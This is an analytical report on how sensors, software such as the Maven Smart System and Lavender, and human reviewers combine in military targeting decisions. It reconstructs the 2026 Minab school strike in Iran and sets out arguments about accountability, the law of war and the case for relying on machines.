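# Relying on sensors, data, algorithms and machines in decisions to kill

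## How people and machines together produce a decision to kill

Targeting means choosing what to attack in war, matching a weapon to it and checking the result. Armed forces now do much of this work with software. An officer considering a strike may see a building as a coloured box on a map, based on drone video, a program's labels for the objects in that video, and a database that somebody filled in years earlier. The people, sensors, databases, software, procedures and weapons that together produce a strike form a targeting assemblage. Usually a person still formally approves the attack, but sometimes a weapon selects its own target after someone has switched it on. People disagree about whether anyone should rely on such an arrangement to decide who dies, and about who is responsible when it goes wrong.

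A well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that gathers intelligence from many sources on one screen, where staff can also plan strikes. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

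*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at over 100,000 in September 2026, twice the January figure. At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets, roughly 340 a day, in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials also cited more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). All these figures come from the Pentagon, which uses the system, and "helping" could mean anything from supplying a map to proposing the target. NATO bought Maven in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, but Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, according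 to *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish news report by TVN24 that draws on Reuters.

### The targeting cycle

The US Department of Defense's manual on joint targeting (2018) divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This sequence is called the targeting cycle or, among soldiers, the kill chain. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the steps, a truck is parked beside a warehouse and may be carrying a missile launcher.

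Finding a target starts with a detection, which can come from an aircraft's camera, a radar-warning receiver or a special-forces team. There is far more footage than analysts can watch. In 2022 a satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. To handle this volume, Maven uses computer vision, meaning programs that learn from example pictures to recognise kinds of object. The programs scan satellite images and live drone video and draw a yellow box around a possible target. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven data from 179 sources.

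The truck comes to an analyst's attention because a model has matched its pixels to a category that people chose long before. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2025) recounts in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* that workers labelled 150,000 images by hand for Project Maven's first training data, using 38 categories, including "ISIS pickup truck". That label includes a claim about who owns the truck, which a camera cannot record. An analyst then accepts or rejects the machine's label. At this point, the doctrine lets staff drop the truck, keep watching it, hand it to the slower process for planned attacks, or enter it on the no-strike list.

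Fixing the truck means establishing where it is and what it is. Staff turn more sensors on it and compare the results. This step should yield a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay within reach. Stored records matter as much as fresh images, and they go out of date. In the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, American intelligence maps failed to show that a building once part of a military base had become a school, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment described in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

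Tracking keeps sensors on the target until the attack has had its effect. If the truck drives into a tunnel and the drone loses it, staff must fix it again and perhaps find it again. Maven gives all its users the same live map. It also includes large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. A former technology chief of the programme says these can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. Such a pattern might make an ambiguous truck look suspicious without adding any fact about its cargo.

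In the next step, which the manual also calls "target", somebody decides to attack. Operations staff first validate the target by checking that the truck fits the commander's guidance, that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire), and that no restriction protects it. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and submit an option to whoever has the authority to approve it. Klare reports that Maven can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. It also ranks the aircraft or launchers available for a given target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

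According to the manual, this step can take a long time because staff have so much to check. Maven shortens it, and its effect depends heavily on which part of the work it speeds up. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software takes over only the gathering, officers could use the time saved to think longer about each truck or to strike more trucks. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an Army corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS holds that such speed does not reduce rigour, but its evidence covers staffing and tempo and includes no error rates.

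Someone sends the attack order to the crew or the launcher, which a Maven user can do from the same screen. Under the manual, attackers keep checking the target's identity during the attack, so a pilot who sees a family walk up to the truck can still break off, though this may not be possible once a missile is in the air.

Assessment is the last step in the cycle and can start it again. The initial check confirms that the weapon hit the target and estimates the damage, so a bomb that accurately hit the wrong warehouse would pass. Suchman's central criticism of "precision" warfare is that militaries use the word for how accurately a weapon reaches its target, without examining whether the target was valid. Under the doctrine, a later assessment does cover harm to civilians. But according to Klare, Maven can turn damage reports into new target lists in minutes, and a mistake that nobody has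 caught by then could carry over into the next round.

The six steps can happen without six separate offices or six separate deliberations. An aircraft with both a camera and a missile can carry out the whole sequence, and the 2018 manual already allowed for "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process" in such cases. Maven also compresses some of this process at a headquarters. Stanley says the work used to run through eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

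### Relying on information, on a recommendation, on a selection

People can rely on machines in this cycle in different ways, and arguments about "AI in war" often conflate them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to this and distinguishes between systems that process intelligence, systems that nominate targets, and weapons that engage targets on their own.

An officer who relies on a machine's information decides for herself, but she bases her decision on what software has put together. One product that Wood and colleagues discuss summarizes intercepted Russian speech in bullet points. A poorly trained system could label a phrase that is harmless in one region as a threat, and an officer who reasoned faultlessly from the summary would still reach the wrong conclusion.

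Reliance on machines goes further when software recommends whom or what to strike. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely their data resembled those of known militants. It marked some 37,000 people as probable militants, according to reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham that Suchman cites. One of Abraham's sources in Israeli intelligence said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, enough to confirm that the person was a man. The public account of Lavender rests largely on such interviews. The Israeli military says, according to the news magazine Outlook India, that software only helps its analysts cross-reference information, and that people pick the targets, authorized officers approve them, and a commander makes the final decision on each strike.

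Maven and Lavender are both decision-support systems, software that gathers, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. As its users describe it, Maven encourages people to rely on both information and recommendations. Wood and colleagues note that a system that recommends may make the same mistakes, with the same severity, as one that only processes intelligence. But they worry that recommendations can lead people to hand over to the system the judgment of who might live or die, and that the way a screen presents an option can incline people to accept it.

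People who use an autonomous weapon rely on the machine to select the target. The most widely cited definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select one or more targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, fit a general "target profile". The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when.

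This definition does not require AI. Landmines meet it, as do the guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a warship and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Militaries mostly use such weapons against objects like missiles and radars, in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees militaries relaxing these limits. Its definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already chosen, and its paper does not cover decision-support systems.

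### Where decision support shades into autonomy

On paper the boundary is clean, since either a person chooses the target or the weapon does. In use it frays from both sides.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Operators had directed it towards the station. Investigators who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to have used visual recognition to choose the exact point of attack, probably some propane tanks on the premises. Outlook India gives this account from a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and specialists and had no confirmation from Russia. If this account is right, one could say either that the operators selected the target and the software only aimed, or that the operators chose the area and the software selected the target within it.

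Governments have met this difficulty in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts, covers a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In September 2026 the group's chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular military formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses what to strike. A weapon that chooses targets from a class falls within the definition. Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone does so depends on what its operators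 had decided before they launched it, which cannot be determined from the wreckage.

Jamming blurs the boundary between remotely controlled and autonomous weapons mid-flight. Ukrainian firms sell modules for "last mile" autonomy, which let a drone complete its attack after it has lost contact with the pilot. Such a drone takes off under remote control and may be an autonomous weapon by the time it hits, depending on whether the pilot had already marked the target. Ukraine's defence ministry describes interceptor drones that are not autonomous weapons, because an operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command to engage before the interceptor completes the attack itself.

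The line between decision support and autonomous weapons blurs when people approve targets out of habit. An analyst who checks only that a name belongs to a man has formally made the decision, but the software did nearly all of the selecting. Neither the Red Cross definition nor the experts' draft covers this case, because a human did intervene. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears this bias could turn the approval of targets into "a mere formality". Public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

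So a rule that applies only to autonomous weapons would miss much of how people and machines together decide to kill. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on these weapons and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The instrument would probably not cover decision-support software such as Maven when an officer approves each strike.

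### Responsibility and the law of war

Responsibility, accountability and liability need separate meanings, though newspapers use the words almost interchangeably. A person is morally responsible for a death if he or she can fairly be blamed for it. Accountability is the practice of making a person or an institution explain an act and bear its consequences. Liability is responsibility that a court or other legal body can enforce. One can easily apply without another. An officer who approves a strike on the warehouse without checking may deserve blame even if no inquiry questions her and no court has jurisdiction. A state may owe compensation for a strike in which no individual behaved badly.

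International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, governs such strikes. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, and three of its rules come up in almost every argument about targeting.

- Distinction: the parties must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants, at military objectives and at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting.
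- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

Whether a strike is proportionate depends on what the attackers expected, and whether they took sufficient precautions depends on what they could feasibly have done. A strike is therefore not unlawful merely because it kills civilians. Much depends on the information the decision-makers had, and in a modern headquarters software largely determines what information they see.

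The ICRC argues that all three rules presuppose human judgement about a particular situation, and that people remain accountable for these judgements and cannot delegate them to machines. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon does not know which strike it will make, so she must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active.

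All of this concerns armed conflict. Policing falls under human rights law, which is much stricter. Police may intentionally kill only when they cannot otherwise protect life, and they have no enemy they may shoot on sight. An argument that would justify relying on a machine in armed conflict therefore does not carry over to policing.

### Four positions and what divides them

People who have thought about these systems take, broadly, one of four views.

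- Militaries should rely on machines wherever machines make fewer mistakes than people, because fewer mistakes mean fewer dead civilians.
- No machine should select a human being to be killed, however accurate it becomes, because that choice demands a moral judgement that a machine cannot make.
- Militaries may use these systems as long as people keep meaningful human control over them, a standard that its supporters define in competing ways.
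- The search for the person or the machine that decides is a mistake, because the decision emerges from the whole assemblage and no single point of decision remains.

Part of the disagreement is factual. People disagree about whether machines identify targets better than people do. The hope of reducing harm depends on their doing so, but someone who objects to machine killing in principle can accept that they do and still object. People also disagree about whether human review catches the machine's errors. If it seldom does, an officer's approval protects few people, and the case for relying on machines under human control is weaker. The rest of the disagreement is about whether anyone remains morally responsible for a wrongful death when dozens of people and programs each contributed a little, and whether the law can hold any of them liable.

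## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite wing of Iran's military, and the American targeting database still listed it as part of that base. Journalists have since traced the mistake through seven years of notes, reviews and staffing decisions. The case is a good test for all four positions, because software, several rounds of human review and a commander's approval all came before the launch.

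### The morning of the strike

The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Associated Press (AP) used video, satellite images and interviews to establish what happened that morning. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who told him that their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after driving off.

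Human Rights Watch, in *US/Israel* (2026), examined 14 videos and photographs of the aftermath and about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years. The munitions directly hit separate buildings across the compound, including the school, which points to accurate guided weapons and makes a stray missile unlikely. The error therefore lay in the choice of target, and Suchman says militaries leave that part of "precision" unexamined. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, but AP could not verify the number.

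Counts of the dead vary. The most careful comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties. According to AP, it identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff and five parents. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 dead and that Iranian state media gave a figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. Some American reports give the total as "nearly 200". The Iranian figures deserve some caution, since the government made the strike a centrepiece of its propaganda and published no list of names.

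### What the Pentagon has said

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials involved in the internal investigation told Bloomberg (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, carried by the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Within a week, two officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably to blame (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). In public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the military was investigating and never targets civilians. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and about four months after the strike he still said, "I don't think it was us."

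Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, ordered a full investigation in March and put an Air Force general from outside his command in charge. The general's team submitted its findings in April, and Central Command has been reviewing them since. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the review has taken so long because the failures went back years and involved many layers. That may be true, but the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain itself after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

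In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some staff they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by calling the investigation ongoing, as it still did in October, although officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. There was no known release by mid-November. On 17 November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still working from the available evidence when they assessed the strike in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. By then, UN investigators had found reasonable grounds to call the strike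 a war crime.

Anyone can check the satellite images, the videos and much of what Airwars found. But almost all the evidence about what happened inside the American military comes from anonymous officials describing a document that the public cannot read, and some of those officials may work for the offices at fault.

### How a school stayed listed as a naval base

The school building once belonged to the base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance to the school. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that commercial images show the dividing walls finished by 2017 and, in 2018, brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website, and Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings, as Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans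 — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Public sources were enough to identify the building as a school. But AP found that it was still inside the same outer wall as the base and that some of its pupils were the children of Guard officers, so an analyst with an old map and little time could easily have taken it all for one military site.

One analyst did notice in 2019, while reviewing possible future targets, and recorded a remark about the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Bloomberg reported this in June in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times.

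Whether sharing data between the two systems would have prevented the strike depends on what the analyst wrote, and the accounts differ. Bloomberg's sources describe a remark about changes at the site, while AP's source, a US official, says the analyst identified the building as a school. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been taken off the list, so if the analyst wrote that, sharing the data would probably have been enough. If the analyst only mentioned a new wall, somebody would also have had to follow it up.

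There is some reason to doubt that anybody would have. Bloomberg's sources say that staff reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, and nobody updated the database. Those reviewers were in the best position to correct the record. Either they failed to recognise a school, or they recognised one and left the entry unchanged. Better links between databases would not have helped in the first case.

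The age of the imagery raises the same doubt. NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But the walls and the pitch were already visible from space in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the school, and the people who looked at it saw a military compound because the label led them to expect one.

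The database dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both systems, therefore had ample warning that old entries were common, even if nobody in charge knew about this one. The "target coding" that the agency passed to Central Command labelled the school building a military target, according to preliminary findings reported in The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

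This wrong entry was the failure most clearly necessary for the strike on the school. With a correct entry, the school would almost certainly have been ruled out as a target before planners drew up the opening assault. The other failures matter because each was a missed chance to catch the error.

### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every minute and a half. Talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, and staff had only days to assess and approve all the targets, according to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's findings.

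Maven's speed made such a list possible, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance and kept on a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers check. This is more likely than software picking out the school in minutes, and if it is right, the software at most moved an old entry up the list. None of the public reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself.

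The proposed target then passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Investigators found that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout, The New Indian Express reports. Reviewers commonly recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison here. Commanders can also order a separate, optional check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but according to The Decoder it remains unclear whether Central Command vetted this target.

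Three people told CNN that the targeting systems carried warnings that some records on Iran were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two of them said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. This is hard to reconcile with the reported high confidence, unless the warnings were so common that people stopped treating them as a reason for doubt. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders could have known that the record was unreliable, though not that there was a school at the site.

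More time might not have changed the result, since earlier reviewers had years and either missed the school or left the entry uncorrected. But buildings do not move, so commanders under less pressure could have postponed every target with an outdated record until someone had checked a current photograph. Maven's contribution is harder to judge. The entry would have been just as wrong without it, but planners might have managed only a few hundred targets in the same time, and this one might not have been among them. The Pentagon has not said how highly the site ranked.

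### The staff who were gone and the check that Maven did not make

In 2022 the Pentagon set up a programme to reduce civilian deaths. Its staff were to map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risks in depth. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) describes in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. About 200 people had worked on it, and former personnel say the administration cut some 90 per cent of the mission. Central Command reduced its team from ten people to one and later brought back a handful, according to Straight Arrow News. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

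The cuts also affected the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that had been updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals, churches and mosques. Wes Bryant, who led its work on assessing civilian harm, told AP that the updating stopped after Hegseth shrank the office. An up-to-date list that included the school could have stopped the strike even while the main database was wrong. But Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date while he worked there, so the updating was far from finished when the cuts ended it.

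It is uncertain whether a full team would have caught the mistake. Ten people would each have had more than 100 targets to examine within days. But their job would have been to find the civilians near a target, so they would have had more reason to search for a playground. A targeting officer checks whether the evidence supports the military label, and will conclude that it does if every document repeats the label. One former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing followed naturally from the staff cuts and from Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". Allam's sources say the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the year as a whole. Hegseth and his advisers could have foreseen that, and Central Command certainly knew how few people it had left.

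Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some of the remaining Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. This goes beyond automation bias, because these personnel seem to have trusted the program to make a check it was not making.

In a statement that Hindustan Times quotes, Palantir says it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. This is compatible with what the officials say, because a program can work as designed while its users depend on a function it does not have. Judging how much of the misunderstanding Palantir was responsible for would require the contract and the training materials, which should show what the company promised and what officers learned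 to expect. Central Command's trainers and Palantir's engineers were best placed to notice the misunderstanding.

After the attack came to light, Palantir built new tools for Maven. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule the target out, and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. Whether the tools would have saved the school depends on what they search. If they only compared military records with one another, they might have missed the error, because the main record was wrong and the analyst's remark was in a separate, unconnected system. They would have had a good chance of catching it if they also searched the web or compared satellite images over time.

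### Rival accounts of who or what was at fault

Defense One (2026) blames reliance on AI, arguing that the strike indicates Maven lets the targeting process run faster than people can validate it. The rushed approvals, ignored warnings and misplaced trust in the software fit this explanation well. It accounts less well for the years before the war, when the entry became wrong and reviewers did not correct it. Nobody was in a hurry then, and a slow process would have passed on the same error. Maven may have made it more likely that someone acted on the entry, but there is no sign that it created the entry.

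The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof blames the Pentagon as an institution. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and the Kabul strike of 2021. The 2015 strike predates Project Maven, so the Pentagon made that mistake without such software. This account also best explains why so many checks failed together, because the same institution put off replacing the database, left the analyst's tool unconnected and cut the civilian-harm staff. Its weakness is that "the Pentagon" covers a great many people, including the analyst who wrote the remark in 2019, who is not reported to have done anything wrong.

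Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame humans, specifically the thousands who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for the target lists. He published this in March, before the reports about the 2019 remark, the ignored warnings and the reliance on Maven. The later evidence complicates his sources' account, because at least one of those analysts noticed the change, and commanders and political leaders also made choices that had nothing to do with reading photographs.

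Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error because it can process far more information than people can. He says a closer look at the imagery, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. He is probably right about the search, but the military was already using AI in this campaign, and that did not prevent it. His argument supports building a machine that checks for reasons not to attack, which Palantir reportedly did only after the strike.

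## The case for relying on machines to reduce harm

Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have spotted the school in Minab belongs to an older line of argument, whose supporters start from how people behave in war. Soldiers panic, get tired, take revenge and misread what they see, and civilians die as a result. If a machine would kill fewer people wrongly, an army that turns it down is accepting deaths it could have prevented. The argument has four steps:

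1. A state at war will attack certain targets by one means or another.
2. In some of those attacks, a machine would cause less wrongful death than the people who would otherwise do the job.
3. Of two ways to achieve the same legitimate aim, a state ought to choose the one that causes less wrongful death, unless some weightier reason counts against it.
4. So refusing the machine in those cases costs lives, and whoever refuses it owes a weightier reason.

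Supporters of autonomous weapons judge them by results. They compare the machine with the people actually available, such as an exhausted 19-year-old at a checkpoint, so it need not be perfect. Christian Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the British Parliament describes a central divide between advocates of autonomy, who expect ethically better outcomes, and opponents, who usually insist that only human moral agency can restrain weapons enough. Whether machines do identify targets better than people is an empirical question. People who think that a machine's choice to kill violates human dignity believe this violation matters more than better results.

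### Machines without fear or revenge

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is the best-known defence of the claim that machines could behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice it without reservation. Engineers may eventually give it sensors that observe a battlefield better than human senses do, and they can design it without the emotions that cloud judgement. Arkin attributes the persistence of war crimes partly to heavy losses, which make troops want revenge, and to derogatory names that dehumanise the enemy. In a lecture at the Naval Postgraduate School, he said that humans are not designed for warfare, because armies ask them to act against their survival instincts.

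Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and does not slow down. If it carries a bomb, soldiers who wait for a better look will die, so they may shoot a family whose brakes have failed. A robot can wait, because if there is a bomb, the army loses only the robot.

Arkin also designed a safeguard for such a machine, a program called the "ethical governor" that checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement before the robot can fire. It allows the attack only if no rule prohibits it and the robot's orders require it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes an early report in which Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

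These reasons are strongest for the mistakes and crimes that frightened or angry people commit at close range. They apply much less to Minab, where a governor that relied on the same outdated database entry as the planners would probably have allowed the missile strike. Elke Schwarz, who studies military ethics at Queen Mary University of London, says that AI systems are only as good as their data, and that comprehensive, current data is hard to get in a war.

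Remote control already provides part of what Arkin wants. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away can wait almost as easily as a robot, because nobody is shooting at her. The absence of fear is therefore a good reason to take people out of the vehicle, but a weaker one for removing them from the decision.

### The duty to spare soldiers

In a paper on the duty to use drones, the philosopher Bradley Strawser bases his argument on protecting soldiers. His principle of unnecessary risk holds that, other things being equal, anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to lethal danger if safer means would achieve the goal equally well. The principle applies only if the safer means are just and do not make the world worse. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a person can, it would be wrong to send the person. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone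 Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe for the warrior's better protection".

Harv Smyth, the head of the Royal Air Force, made a military version of this argument in November 2026. According to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian news report *Великобритания проектира последния си пилотиран изтребител, после*, he adapted the wartime slogan "steel, not flesh" to "autonomy, not flesh". He said that AI never tires, does not black out in a tight turn and is not mentally drained after a ten-hour mission, but that it would not replace responsibility for military decisions.

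Strawser's principle is hard to reject within its scope, but that scope is sometimes narrower than its military supporters need. He was writing about drones whose remote pilots still choose the targets, so his argument for sparing the pilot does not by itself justify letting the aircraft choose them. The principle also protects soldiers directly, but civilians only through its requirement that the safer means be just. It therefore does not permit an army to reduce its own losses by shifting the danger onto people on the ground.

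The goal must also be good. An article in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) suggests that the duty to remove soldiers from danger is less compelling when they are ordered to pursue an unjust objective. Richard Knighton, Britain's most senior military officer, unintentionally gave an example in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). He said that if Russia had had the targeting tools of 2026 when it invaded Ukraine, it might have found and destroyed the air defences that Ukraine had moved and hidden. Such tools would have protected Russian pilots and helped the invasion succeed.

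### The lawyers' conditions

Some specialists in the law of war think a state may lawfully use an autonomous weapon that can meet the law's standards. Marco Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, sees advantages in such weapons but lists several issues states would have to settle.

- They must clarify the accountability of those who make and program the system.
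- They must constantly update the system with information on military advantage, because an object's status as a target, and the harm that would be excessive in attacking it, both depend on how the battle is going.
- They must agree how to compare the machine's performance with that of people carrying out attacks.
- They must work out again which precautions are feasible when a machine attacks.

The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt reached a similar view in 2013, in a reply to critics of these weapons. He separates a weapon's legality from the legality of a particular use. A system that cannot tell civilians from soldiers might be lawful in a tank battle in an empty desert but would be unlawful in a town. If a commander has a machine that would achieve the same result with less civilian harm, the duty to take precautions, which covers the choice of weapons, may also require her to use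 it.

This argument is conditional and does not establish whether any existing system meets the conditions. The ICRC also disputes the argument's starting point, because it holds that the rules themselves call for human judgement.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, now thinks that machines could apply the laws of war. A commission he chaired in 2014 had concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He explains why he changed his mind in *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas). A person approving a strike asks how reliable the intelligence is, how many civilians may die, what the attack would gain and whether it can wait. Omand sees these as trade-offs between values. He argues that commanders can decide in advance how much weight each value gets, and a trained system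 can then calculate the trade-offs, which he expects to reduce errors. The system would also log the weights, so investigators could trace a bad decision to the commander who set them. That is often impossible when somebody decides in three seconds under fire.

Omand offers no error rates, and he concedes that a crowded city is a much harder setting than a minefield at sea. The log would be useful, but it would record false inputs as well as true ones. At Minab, reviewers reportedly had high confidence that the target was military, and they would probably have entered that confidence into the calculation. A badly chosen weight would also affect every strike the system made, whereas one officer's bad judgement affects only the strikes she handles.

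### Speed, jamming and adversaries who will not hold back

Military leaders often add that relying on machines is necessary, because forces that insist on a human choosing each target will lose to forces that do not. This argument is more about winning than reducing harm, though its supporters say that losing would also lead to deaths.

Speed is the most persuasive argument for relying on machines. Omand points out that a hypersonic missile may leave only seconds between the radar warning and the impact, and that a swarm of drones can arrive faster than anyone can assess it. He imagines a British or French warship facing such a swarm in the Strait of Hormuz. A human could set limits in advance and supervise ("on the loop"), but could not approve each shot ("in the loop"). This argument is convincing for a ship defending itself against missiles and drones with few civilians around. It does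 not justify haste in a planned attack, such as the campaign against Iran, in which the United States chose when to start and how many targets to hit on the first day.

Jamming is also a reason to let drones attack autonomously. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones without a communications link found and attacked targets by themselves, reportedly killing Russian soldiers.

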